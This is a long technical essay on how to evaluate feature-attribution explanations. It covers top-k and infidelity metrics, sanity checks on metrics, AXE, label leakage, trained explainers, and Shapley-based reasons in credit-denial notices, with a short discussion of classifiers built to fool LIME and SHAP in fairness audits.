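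The top-k test and the LDS may also agree because of the task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement often depends on only a handful of sentences. In one of their examples, two of 98 sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A method that finds those two sentences will do well on a top-k test and can also predict how most random removals rank by effect. For problems like this, a top-k score is a reasonable substitute for the LDS.

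It is a weaker substitute for checking the values, because the LDS can itself be nearly perfect when the values are far off, as it was for B. Both tests can also favor a value near zero for a sentence that states a fact the language model already knows, because removing that sentence may hardly change the response. The value is correct as a measure of the sentence's effect, but Trinh and colleagues warn that a user may take it to mean that the sentence doesn't support the answer.

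### The definition inside a value test

Testing the values still requires deciding what a correct attribution is. In the earlier OR model, either x₁ or x₂ is enough for a full point, and each has a Shapley value of 0.5. An evaluator who reads these values as forecasts would expect the output to drop by 0.5 when x₁ alone is removed. The actual drop is zero, but the value is still correct under the Shapley definition.

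The term for x₃ doesn't affect this point, so we can drop it and use max(x₁, x₂) as the score. The table gives the mean squared error of three attributions under different choices of what to remove.

| Attribution of (x₁, x₂) | Each feature alone | Both together | All three removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the Shapley values | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |

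Each attribution is best in one column. The second has no well-known name, but it is the best possible forecast when the three removals count equally. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the changes the evaluator makes. It is the gradient for tiny changes to one feature at a time, the effect of each removal when features are removed one at a time, and the Shapley values under a particular weighting of larger sets.

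A high infidelity can therefore mean that a method computed its values badly or that the evaluator tested them for a property they were not meant to have. Calculating the lowest error any attribution could reach helps separate these two cases from error caused by the limits of additive attributions. In the last column of the table, the best attribution has an error of 0.11, because no pair of numbers can match all three removals. The Shapley values are computed correctly and add only 0.06 to that error.

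## Checking an evaluation metric before trusting its rankings

Someone choosing an attribution method for a real model can compare the candidates with many metrics, but these often rank the methods differently. It makes sense to test the metrics first, the way a laboratory checks its scales with a known weight.

### Running the metric where the answer is known

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested three metrics on a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew which pixels it used. Each image has four coloured patches on a dark grey background. The network counts the pixels of each patch colour and gives the highest probability to the most common one. Pixels of the winning colour therefore support the prediction, pixels of the other three colours work against it, and the background doesn't matter.

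They ran eight attribution methods on this network and used the F1 score to measure how well each method's positive values matched the pixels of the winning colour. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so a method scores well only if it credits most of the right pixels and little else. They then ranked the same methods by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which is essentially faithfulness correlation computed on random sets of N pixels.

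The replacement pixels were black, which people can hardly tell apart from the background. But the researchers had built the network to respond unpredictably to any colour outside its dataset, as a trained network might to off-distribution inputs.

The published rank correlations with the F1 score are 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. By these figures, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct one. However, the ranks printed in the paper's appendix give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, so one set must contain an error. No metric comes close to reproducing the correct ranking in either set.

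In the printed ranks, Integrated Gradients came first on insertion and deletion but seventh out of eight on the F1 score, probably because it used black as its baseline. Turning a background pixel black changes this network's output, so Integrated Gradients gave credit to the background. The insertion and deletion tests also turned pixels black. In the known answer, the background gets no credit because the baseline is the background colour. With that baseline, Integrated Gradients' precision rose substantially. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of baseline and doesn't show that the attributions were badly computed.

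Eight methods are also too few to compare the metrics with one another. A rank correlation across eight items has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. If we treat the methods as a random sample, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.69 to 0.71 for insertion and from −0.10 to 0.93 for Sensitivity-N. We also can't estimate how often a metric fails from a single setting, although one setting is enough to show that it sometimes does.

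The correlations were higher, at 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81, for a network without the unpredictable response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar pixels distort the metrics. This is plausible, but according to the appendix, the known answer for this second network included all the relevant pixels, not only those of the winning colour. The comparison therefore changed both the network and the known answer.

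In another of their settings, with eleven methods, the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00. The network in this setting counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. Removing 30 white pixels would leave this output unchanged, so the researchers altered the metrics to remove pixels one at a time and count the removals that changed the output. They note that this count equals the number of white pixels removed. The white pixels are the known answer, so the altered metrics were bound to agree with it, and the near-perfect correlations are little evidence of how the ordinary metrics would do.

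### Consistency across inputs, models and metrics

Without a known answer, evaluators can still check whether a metric gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed this idea from psychological testing, where a test is of little use if it ranks the same people differently each time. They used each metric to rank the attribution methods separately on each image, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. They found that the metrics could be too inconsistent for their rankings to be trusted, and that small differences in how researchers calculated the same metric significantly affected the results.

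Gevaert and colleagues later tested a larger set of metrics and confirmed that different metrics seem to measure different properties. They also found that results from one dataset don't necessarily hold for another.

Rankings can change between models too. When Møller and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on four image networks, their own method, Ra-NEM, had the best average result for insertion area minus deletion area. It came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, an older network. All of its average leads were highly statistically significant, so they would probably persist with new images, but not necessarily with a new network.

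An average can also hide variation in how methods rank on different inputs. If method A outscores method B on 600 of 1,000 images, A is almost certainly better on average. But someone who uses that average to choose an explanation for each image will choose the lower-scoring one 40% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report both the average and the share of inputs on which each method scores higher.

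Inconsistent rankings don't always mean the metric is flawed, because one method may really be better on some images and worse on others. A consistent metric can also be worthless. For example, scoring each method by the length of its name would produce the same ranking every time.

### Scoring explanations that should fail

Evaluators can also test a metric on dummy explanations that contain no information about the model, such as random values, the same value for every feature, or a blob in the middle of every photograph. If the metric doesn't rank these clearly below real attributions, there is little reason to trust it on finer differences.

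Rawal and colleagues included random attributions in a comparison of seven methods on four tabular datasets. The prediction gap measures, PGI and PGU, ranked the random attributions especially high, and none of the eight existing metrics reliably distinguished them from the rest. Averaging over k, the number of top features selected, may have contributed, because every explanation selects the same set when k equals the total number of features, and nearly the same set when k is slightly smaller.

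Testing a metric with random maps isn't enough. In the white-pixel setting from *AttributionLab*, random maps had a deletion score of 0.50, while maps with the same value everywhere had a better (lower) score of 0.44. A constant map doesn't rank the pixels, so its score depends entirely on how the software breaks ties. Tie-breaking could also affect the scores of real attributions with many equal values, such as a LIME explanation in which most coefficients are zero.

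A dummy attribution gets a perfect score on some metrics. *Learn to Rank* reports the average drop, which measures how far the model's score falls when each pixel is multiplied by its attribution, scaled to between 0 and 1. A map of ones leaves the image unchanged, so the drop is zero, the best possible result. Møller and colleagues measure robustness by how little an attribution changes when noise is added to the input. A constant map never changes, so it is perfectly robust. Metrics like these are useful only alongside another metric on which the same dummy scores badly.

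### Metrics that determine their own winner

A metric can pass all these checks and still favour one method by design. Suppose the score is x³, the input is x = 1, and the evaluator asks which single number, multiplied by the change in x, best predicts the change in the score.

- For tiny changes, the best number is 3, which is the gradient.
- For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, it is 6 if the evaluator squares the errors.
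- For a switch to a baseline of 0, it is 1, because the score falls by 1 when x falls by 1.

Rawal and colleagues generalise this point. Many metrics create altered inputs z near the original input x and compute

error = average of F(s(z), s(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ))

where F measures the gap between the model's actual output and the output that the attributions predict. Any such metric defines an attribution method, which is to choose the values aᵢ that make the error as small as possible for each input. No other method can beat it on that metric.

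Yeh and colleagues proved that either the gradient or the Shapley values that SHAP estimates can score best on infidelity, depending on how the evaluator changes the input. Rawal and colleagues add that infidelity with Gaussian noise is a form of LIME. Comparing these three methods by infidelity therefore largely shows which one changes the input the same way the evaluator does.

This argument applies exactly to infidelity and other metrics that score attributions as forecasts. Rawal and colleagues extend it to PGI, where it applies less exactly. PGI uses only the top-k set, so many attribution vectors share the best possible score, and LIME's isn't guaranteed to be among them.

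Circularity is also harmless when the metric measures exactly what the user wants to know. If an engineer wants to know how a little sensor noise would affect a model, the gradient should score best. The metric can still show how far an approximate method falls short of the best possible score. But it isn't a neutral way to compare methods that measure different things.

#### Models built to hide a protected feature

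To see whether this matters in practice, Rawal and colleagues used an existing technique to build models that make LIME or SHAP give misleading explanations. On real records, each model's output depends only on a protected feature, favouring men in credit decisions or white people in criminal justice. On artificial inputs like those that LIME and SHAP create, the output depends on a harmless "foil" feature instead. LIME or SHAP then ranks the foil as the most important feature.

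Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets. They wrote the explanations by hand, each with a single important feature, and checked whether each metric scored the protected feature above the foils. PGU failed in seven of the ten cases, two of which involved ties, and PGI failed in three. AXE, the metric they propose, never failed.

The researchers also scored explanations that named some other feature, neither protected nor a foil. If the correct explanation must score higher than these too, PGI fails in six of the ten cases rather than three, while AXE still succeeds in all ten. On one set of COMPAS models, which use criminal justice records, PGI gave the protected feature a score of 0.006 and other features an average of 0.067.

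PGI adds noise to real records, so it probably triggered the same deceptive behaviour that fooled LIME and SHAP. In a sense it measured the model's response to noise correctly, but an auditor wants to know how the model treats real people, which depends on the protected feature.

### Scoring explanations with similar cases

AXE, short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation", avoids artificial inputs by comparing real records:

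1. Run the model on every record in a dataset and save its predictions.
2. For each record, take the k features with the largest absolute attributions.
3. Find the records with the most similar values for those features, ignoring all the others. Five neighbours is a typical number.
4. Guess the model's prediction for the record from a vote of its neighbours' saved predictions.
5. Report the share of records for which the guess is right.

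AXE is based on the idea that someone who knows the important features should be able to predict the model's output from similar cases. It also doesn't require choosing an amount of noise. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. For an input with x₁ = 2, small noise never changes the output, so PGI gives every explanation a score of zero. AXE gives a high score to an explanation that ranks x₁ first, because nearly all records with similar values of x₁ have the same prediction.

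Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to the diabetes prediction whose four explanations disagreed about the patient's BMI. With the top four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. These scores appear to be the shares of neighbours that the model also classified as diabetic, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour. The result also doesn't resolve the disagreement about BMI. SHAP's attribution for BMI was against diabetes, but AXE uses absolute values, so SHAP would get the same score if that sign were reversed.

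AXE scores, like those of any other metric, need to be compared with the scores of random explanations. If a model gives the same prediction for 75% of records, a vote based on a useless feature will be right about 75% of the time. This may be why the foils scored between 0.68 and 0.77 in the test above. The published algorithm also doesn't exclude a record from its own neighbours. With only one neighbour, a record with a unique value would be its own neighbour, and any feature would appear to predict the model's output perfectly.

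A more serious problem is that AXE can reward features the model doesn't use. If the model uses x₁ and ignores an exact copy, x₂, both features lead to the same neighbours, so the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same score.

AXE can even score an unused feature higher than the features the model uses. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the model predicts the sign of their product. The model doesn't use a third feature, x₃, but x₃ matches the prediction in 80% of records. With k = 1 and many neighbours, x₃ scores about 0.8, while x₁ and x₂ each score about 0.5 because neither alone helps predict the product.

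This weakens AXE as a defence against deception. A bank whose model relied on sex could publish explanations naming a closely correlated feature, such as occupation, and still get a high score. The foils in Rawal and colleagues' test were much easier to detect because they predicted the model's output poorly.

AXE is also built so that the winner is a method that searches for the features whose neighbours best predict the model's output. That goal is sensible for a doctor who wants to anticipate a model's predictions by comparing patients, but poor for an engineer who needs to know which inputs the model would respond to.

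### Choosing features that give away the answer

A score can also rise because the choice of features reveals the class being explained. *Don't be fooled* calls this label leakage.

Suppose half of all patients return to hospital, and a record contains two findings that each point to the right outcome 80% of the time, with independent errors. For one patient, the first finding points to a return and the second points away from it, so the chance of a return given the full record is 50%. An explanation of the class "returns" ranks the first finding highest, and a reader who sees only that finding would estimate an 80% chance of a return. An explanation of "doesn't return" ranks the second finding highest, and a reader who sees only that one would estimate 20%.

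If the software explains whichever outcome actually occurred, the top finding will point to the right answer for every patient like this. That finding then seems to predict the outcome better than the full record does, because the software used the actual outcome to choose it.

Explaining the predicted class avoids this, since the software can compute the prediction from the record alone. *Don't be fooled* proves that such explanations can't predict the true outcome better than the full record on average. But they can make the model's prediction look more certain than it is. In one example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital based on the full discharge summary. If the explanation omits "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain, the chance appears to be 80%.

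The sufficiency of that explanation would be 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25, which by the usual convention is better than zero, the score for a perfect match. Such leakage could also have contributed to LIME's negative sufficiency on the BoolQ questions. Evaluators can avoid rewarding leakage by counting any nonzero sufficiency, positive or negative, as an error.

The paper tested ten attribution methods on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge summaries. A separate network, trained on inputs with random parts hidden, estimated how well the selected features predicted the outcome. Seven of the methods explain one class at a time. On all three datasets, when these methods explained the true outcome, many of them selected features from which the network predicted that outcome better than it did from all the features.

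Some of this excess could come from errors in the separate network. To estimate how much, the researchers used two methods that choose features so that the probabilities of all classes stay close to their original values. These methods can't leak the true outcome on average, but their scores were still sometimes slightly higher than the score for the full input. Their excess was smaller than that of the other methods, so leakage probably explains most of the difference.

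Explaining one class is useful when the question is about that class. A chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule raise its predicted chance of stopping bacterial growth, and evidence for the opposite outcome would be a distraction. But a high score doesn't show that the selected parts contain more information than the whole molecule.

### Training an attribution on the metric

Two methods from 2026, Ra-NEM and AHA, learn directly from insertion and deletion scores. Ra-NEM had the highest average on the four image networks, at 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which tests thousands of random masks, and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM took about 4 milliseconds per image, while RISE took almost 13 seconds.

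Møller and colleagues tested one of the networks with removed pixels replaced by noise, zeros or a blur, and Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with all three. But Ra-NEM had been trained with the same three kinds of replacement. A fairer test of whether its lead depends on the replacement would use one that was not used in training.

According to *Learn to Rank*, which introduces AHA, a method trained this way to choose pixels individually can learn to remove them in fine patterns that disrupt the network, so the score falls even if those pixels had little to do with the prediction. AHA therefore ranks square regions during training, varies their size and position at random, and penalizes isolated high values.

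The paper also reports results on ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their surroundings. The table compares AHA with three other methods on the same 5,000 images. Like AHA, MDA targets the insertion and deletion scores, but it searches for the best order separately for each image.

| Method | Aims at insertion and deletion scores | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | ROAD difference (higher is better) |
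|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | No | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| TIS | No | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | Yes | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | Yes | 0.716 | 0.555 |

AHA ranks first on both metrics, but its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012. MDA beats TIS on the scores it is designed to optimize but loses to it on ROAD. The two columns measure slightly different things, so the gap sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the reversal suggests that part of MDA's advantage is specific to those scores. ROAD is also a removal test, and it uses only the order of the pixels, so a metric less similar to those scores might show a larger change.

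MDA also had the second-worst average drop in the paper's main comparison, at 49%, compared with 11% for TIS and 16% for AHA. This is weaker evidence against MDA, since a map of all ones would score best on this metric.

In a more direct test of AHA, the researchers retrained an image network with a white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. AHA had been trained to explain the original network, so its maps at first highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses. After a few extra training steps on the test image with the altered network, the maps shifted to the circle. Optimising the scores can therefore reveal something real about a model. The test also shows that a trained explainer can keep describing an old model after its developers have changed it, and the developers might not notice.

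Møller and colleagues argue that, for anyone who wants good insertion and deletion curves, optimising them directly is a principled way to produce attributions. Someone who wants a ranking whose top pixels preserve a network's prediction can reasonably train for that, just as developers train classifiers to be accurate. The evaluator still has to use images not used in training, as both teams did.

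*Learn to Rank* more cautiously calls the two scores "proxy measures of explanation quality". If they are just proxies, a high score after training shows only that the training worked. Evidence that the explanations are faithful in any broader sense has to come from a test that the method didn't train on.

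## Choosing an evaluation for the explanation's use

No single test could show that an explanation is faithful in every sense, because people can use the same attribution vector to make different claims. A reader may take it as a forecast of how the score would change, as a ranking, or as a short list of the features with the highest values. That list could mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to support it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics disagree because the word "faithfulness" leaves such choices open, and that the explanation's use can settle some of them.

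They split a metric into three parts: a rule ν for choosing altered inputs to compare with the original, an assessment ℓ of the model's response to each one, and a way A of combining the assessments. With ω for a single comparison, the formula is

faithfulness = A over ω drawn from ν of [ℓ(ω)]

Comprehensiveness and the average drop that Samek and colleagues use, for example, have the same assessment, since a large fall in the score is favourable in both. Their comparisons differ because the average drop covers many values of k. Infidelity has a different assessment, the squared error of a forecast.

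Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They conclude that the metrics test different claims rather than measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. If they are right, averaging several metrics won't bring an evaluator closer to the truth the way averaging noisy measurements would. The framework doesn't cover tests that retrain the model, and it doesn't determine which choices are correct.

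### One model, three winners

The proof that metrics can reverse each other's rankings uses a model with four features, all equal to 1, and a baseline of zero. The model's score is 20 with all four features present. Removing x₁, x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The features interact, so the scores for pairs can't be worked out from these drops. The score is 1 with only x₁ and x₂ present, 7 with only x₂ and x₃, 6 with only x₃ and x₄, and 5 with only x₁ and x₄.

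| Attribution | Top-2 set | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The vector (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points. Removing x₃ and x₄ together loses 19 points, although removing x₃ alone loses only 2 and removing x₄ alone loses only 1.

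The reversals occur even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score. None of the three vectors satisfies additive completeness, but rescaling each one to sum to 20 leaves all the rankings unchanged, so the reversals don't depend on the vectors' totals.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B requires American lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing an applicant, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which interprets the rule, says in its *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, though the CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help. The notice needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may say "length of residence" instead of "too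 short a period of residence".

The lender must also disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The explanation must therefore be faithful rather than plausible. This requirement is still in force after the 2026 amendments to Regulation B. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns these notices.

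Here the explanation is itself a short list of features, so an evaluator has good reason to judge the features as a set. The list should contain the features that counted most against the applicant, which means ranking them by signed rather than absolute contributions to the refusal.

The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score. The lender may use other methods that give substantially similar results.

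These two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Compared with the average of all applicants, the refused loan applicant from the earlier example loses 1.2 points for missed payments and 0.3 for her short time in the job, and gains 0.5 for her income. If people who barely pass have, on average, an income of 64 thousand, debt payments of 30% of income, 3 years in the job and 1.5 missed payments, then compared with them she loses 0.4 points for missed payments, her time in the job makes no difference, and her income, which helped her in the first comparison, loses her 0.2.

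#### Choosing the reference profile

Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for more complex models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a reference profile that the lender would approve. The factors that contribute most to the gap become the stated reasons.

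The procedure was tested on a neural network trained on data from 50,000 simulated customers. The network refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted chance of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile. The length of her credit history accounted for 59.5% of the gap in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 31.2%.

Most of that gap has little to do with the refusal. In log-odds, the applicant was 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cut-off, so she would have passed after closing about 7% of the gap. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference near the cut-off suits these notices better. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant see where she fell short. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but didn't use one in their illustration.

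Even near the cut-off, there is more than one reasonable reference. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had barely passed, delinquency was the main reason for her refusal. The main reason became her use of revolving credit when the same model compared her, with the same record, to barely passing people whose delinquency histories were more like hers. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, contributions can add up exactly to the gap even if the lender chose an inappropriate reference.

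The lender also has to decide what counts as one factor. For another applicant in the Wells Fargo test, the two largest contributions came from the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the amount past due. A two-reason notice would have described nearly the same problem twice. After Nair and colleagues grouped closely related features, late payments accounted for 75.7% of the gap and the length of credit history for 30.2%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because other factors counted in the applicant's favour.

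#### Dividing a joint effect

Shanklin and colleagues find a harder problem with using Shapley values. Suppose an applicant's short credit history and high credit use together raise her log-odds of default by 4 points, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 points on its own, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

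The usual top-k tests give conflicting results about which notice is better. Comprehensiveness favours naming credit use, because replacing delinquency and credit use with reference values lowers the log-odds by 7, while replacing delinquency and inquiries lowers them by 5.5. Sufficiency favours the Shapley notice, because keeping only delinquency and inquiries preserves 5.5 of the 9.5 points, while keeping only delinquency and credit use preserves 3.

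In this case, comprehensiveness would better serve an applicant looking for errors in her record. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when two factors overlap, as in the earlier OR model, because neither would get any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects. Dividing a joint effect between the factors avoids counting the same points twice, but the lender still has to justify using the resulting shares to decide what to tell the applicant.

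### When attribution values can't predict the effect of a change

An applicant who has received the reasons may ask whether changing something would help. A list of features doesn't show which way to change them, and signed attribution values may not either.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that satisfy additive completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

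Suppose two models each have a single feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Model A's score is x/2. Model B's score rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 point per unit. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method with additive completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 2 raises A's score and lowers B's, so the attribution alone can't show which way the score will move.

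The theorem extends this to any two kinds of behaviour near the input that someone might want to tell apart, such as rising and falling. Take any rule that decides between them from the attribution. Let sensitivity be the lowest rate at which the rule recognises one behaviour, across all models that have it, and let specificity be the lowest rate for the other. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

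A coin flip already achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

The theorem is about a rule's worst case, so the rule could still do well on most of the models people train. The theorem also doesn't apply to every attribution method, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as if it did. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes.

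They also give an average-case result for the simple models axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. This result holds only if the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the published proposition. If n is 2 and the baseline is fixed at 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models. A baseline close to the input can therefore make the attribution's sign much more informative about the slope.

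#### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image collections with ten networks for each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the output was higher on average after increases than after decreases. They used the result as the reference answer. They also tested whether attributions could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive, which would help someone looking for a spurious feature.

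SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Part of this failure comes from how the researchers read the attributions. If a feature's attribution is above some threshold, their rule predicts that raising the feature will raise the output, regardless of whether the feature is above or below its baseline. The refused loan applicant has SHAP values of 0.5 for income, 0.4 for debt share, −0.3 for years in job and −1.2 for missed payments. With a threshold of zero, the rule predicts that more debt would raise her score and another year in the job would lower it. Both predictions are wrong, so the rule gets two of the four features right, the same as guessing, even though the model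 is linear and the SHAP values are exact.

Dividing each value by the feature's distance from its average recovers all four coefficients. The rule doesn't account for this distance, which may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since features are rarely below their minimum. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible rule.

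### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. Suppose a developer asks whether changing one feature by up to 5% of its range can change the output by more than 1%, and that the output never changes faster than the feature. If the output does change by 1% somewhere in that 5% interval, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the interval. A dozen random queries within the interval would then detect the change more than 90% of the time, and would never report an effect for a feature that has none.

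The number of queries needed grows exponentially when features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that similar reliability for the ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 queries. They also assume a known limit on how fast the output can change, which a developer may not have for a real network.

For the loan applicant, a single query to the model can be enough. If the bank's record is wrong and she has missed one payment instead of two, her score would be 0.7 instead of −0.1. This is a reference answer because anyone with access to the model can check it without first agreeing on how to divide credit among the features. An evaluator can use such answers to score attributions, or give them to the applicant instead of an attribution.

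The answer covers only the change the evaluator made. Another year in the job may also raise her income, and the bank may retrain its model before she applies again.

A true reason for a decision can be poor advice on how to change it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates language models' explanations of denied requests on both counts. A judge model separately rates whether the stated reasons are true of the case and whether changing exactly the named facts would reverse the denial. An explanation can pass the first test and fail the second if it names only one of two broken rules that would each lead to a denial.

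The table matches four common uses to a suitable test.

| Use | What to test | Role of a top-k score |
|---|---|---|
| Listing reasons for a decision | Whether the named factors counted most towards it, relative to a justified reference | Suitable, with signed values and the list's actual length |
| Finding a spurious feature | Whether realistic changes to that feature change the output | Can suggest features to check, but may miss a relevant one |
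| Advising a change | Whether the exact change reverses the decision | Little, since a set gives no direction or amount |
| Dividing up a score | Whether signs and sizes match the chosen rule for dividing credit | Can't check the values, even if they sum to the right total |

### What to publish with a top-k score

The ten-item checklist from Sarpong and Commey covers the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, the model, the output being explained, what counts as a feature, the number of samples and any known weaknesses of the method. They also ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. In their credit-risk example, SHAP has an infidelity of 0.012, but they give no score for random attributions to compare it with.

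A top-k result needs some further details. The bank could report the following about the refused applicant, using the people who barely passed as its reference:

- **Claim and score:** The bank claims that missed payments and income counted most towards the refusal, and it explains the log-odds of refusal.
- **Ranking and k:** It ranks features by signed contribution and uses k = 2 because the notice gives two reasons. No features are tied at the cut-off.
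- **Removal:** It replaces both features with the averages for people who barely passed and leaves the others unchanged.
- **Result and comparison:** Comprehensiveness is 0.6, compared with an average of 0.1 for a random pair of features.
- **Another baseline:** With the averages for all applicants, the same pair scores 0.7, but missed payments and years in job score 1.5.

The last item shows that whether income is chosen as a reason depends on the reference, so the bank should also say why it compared her with people who barely passed. If the bank reports an average over many applicants, it should give the sampling error and how often the chosen features beat a random set of the same size.
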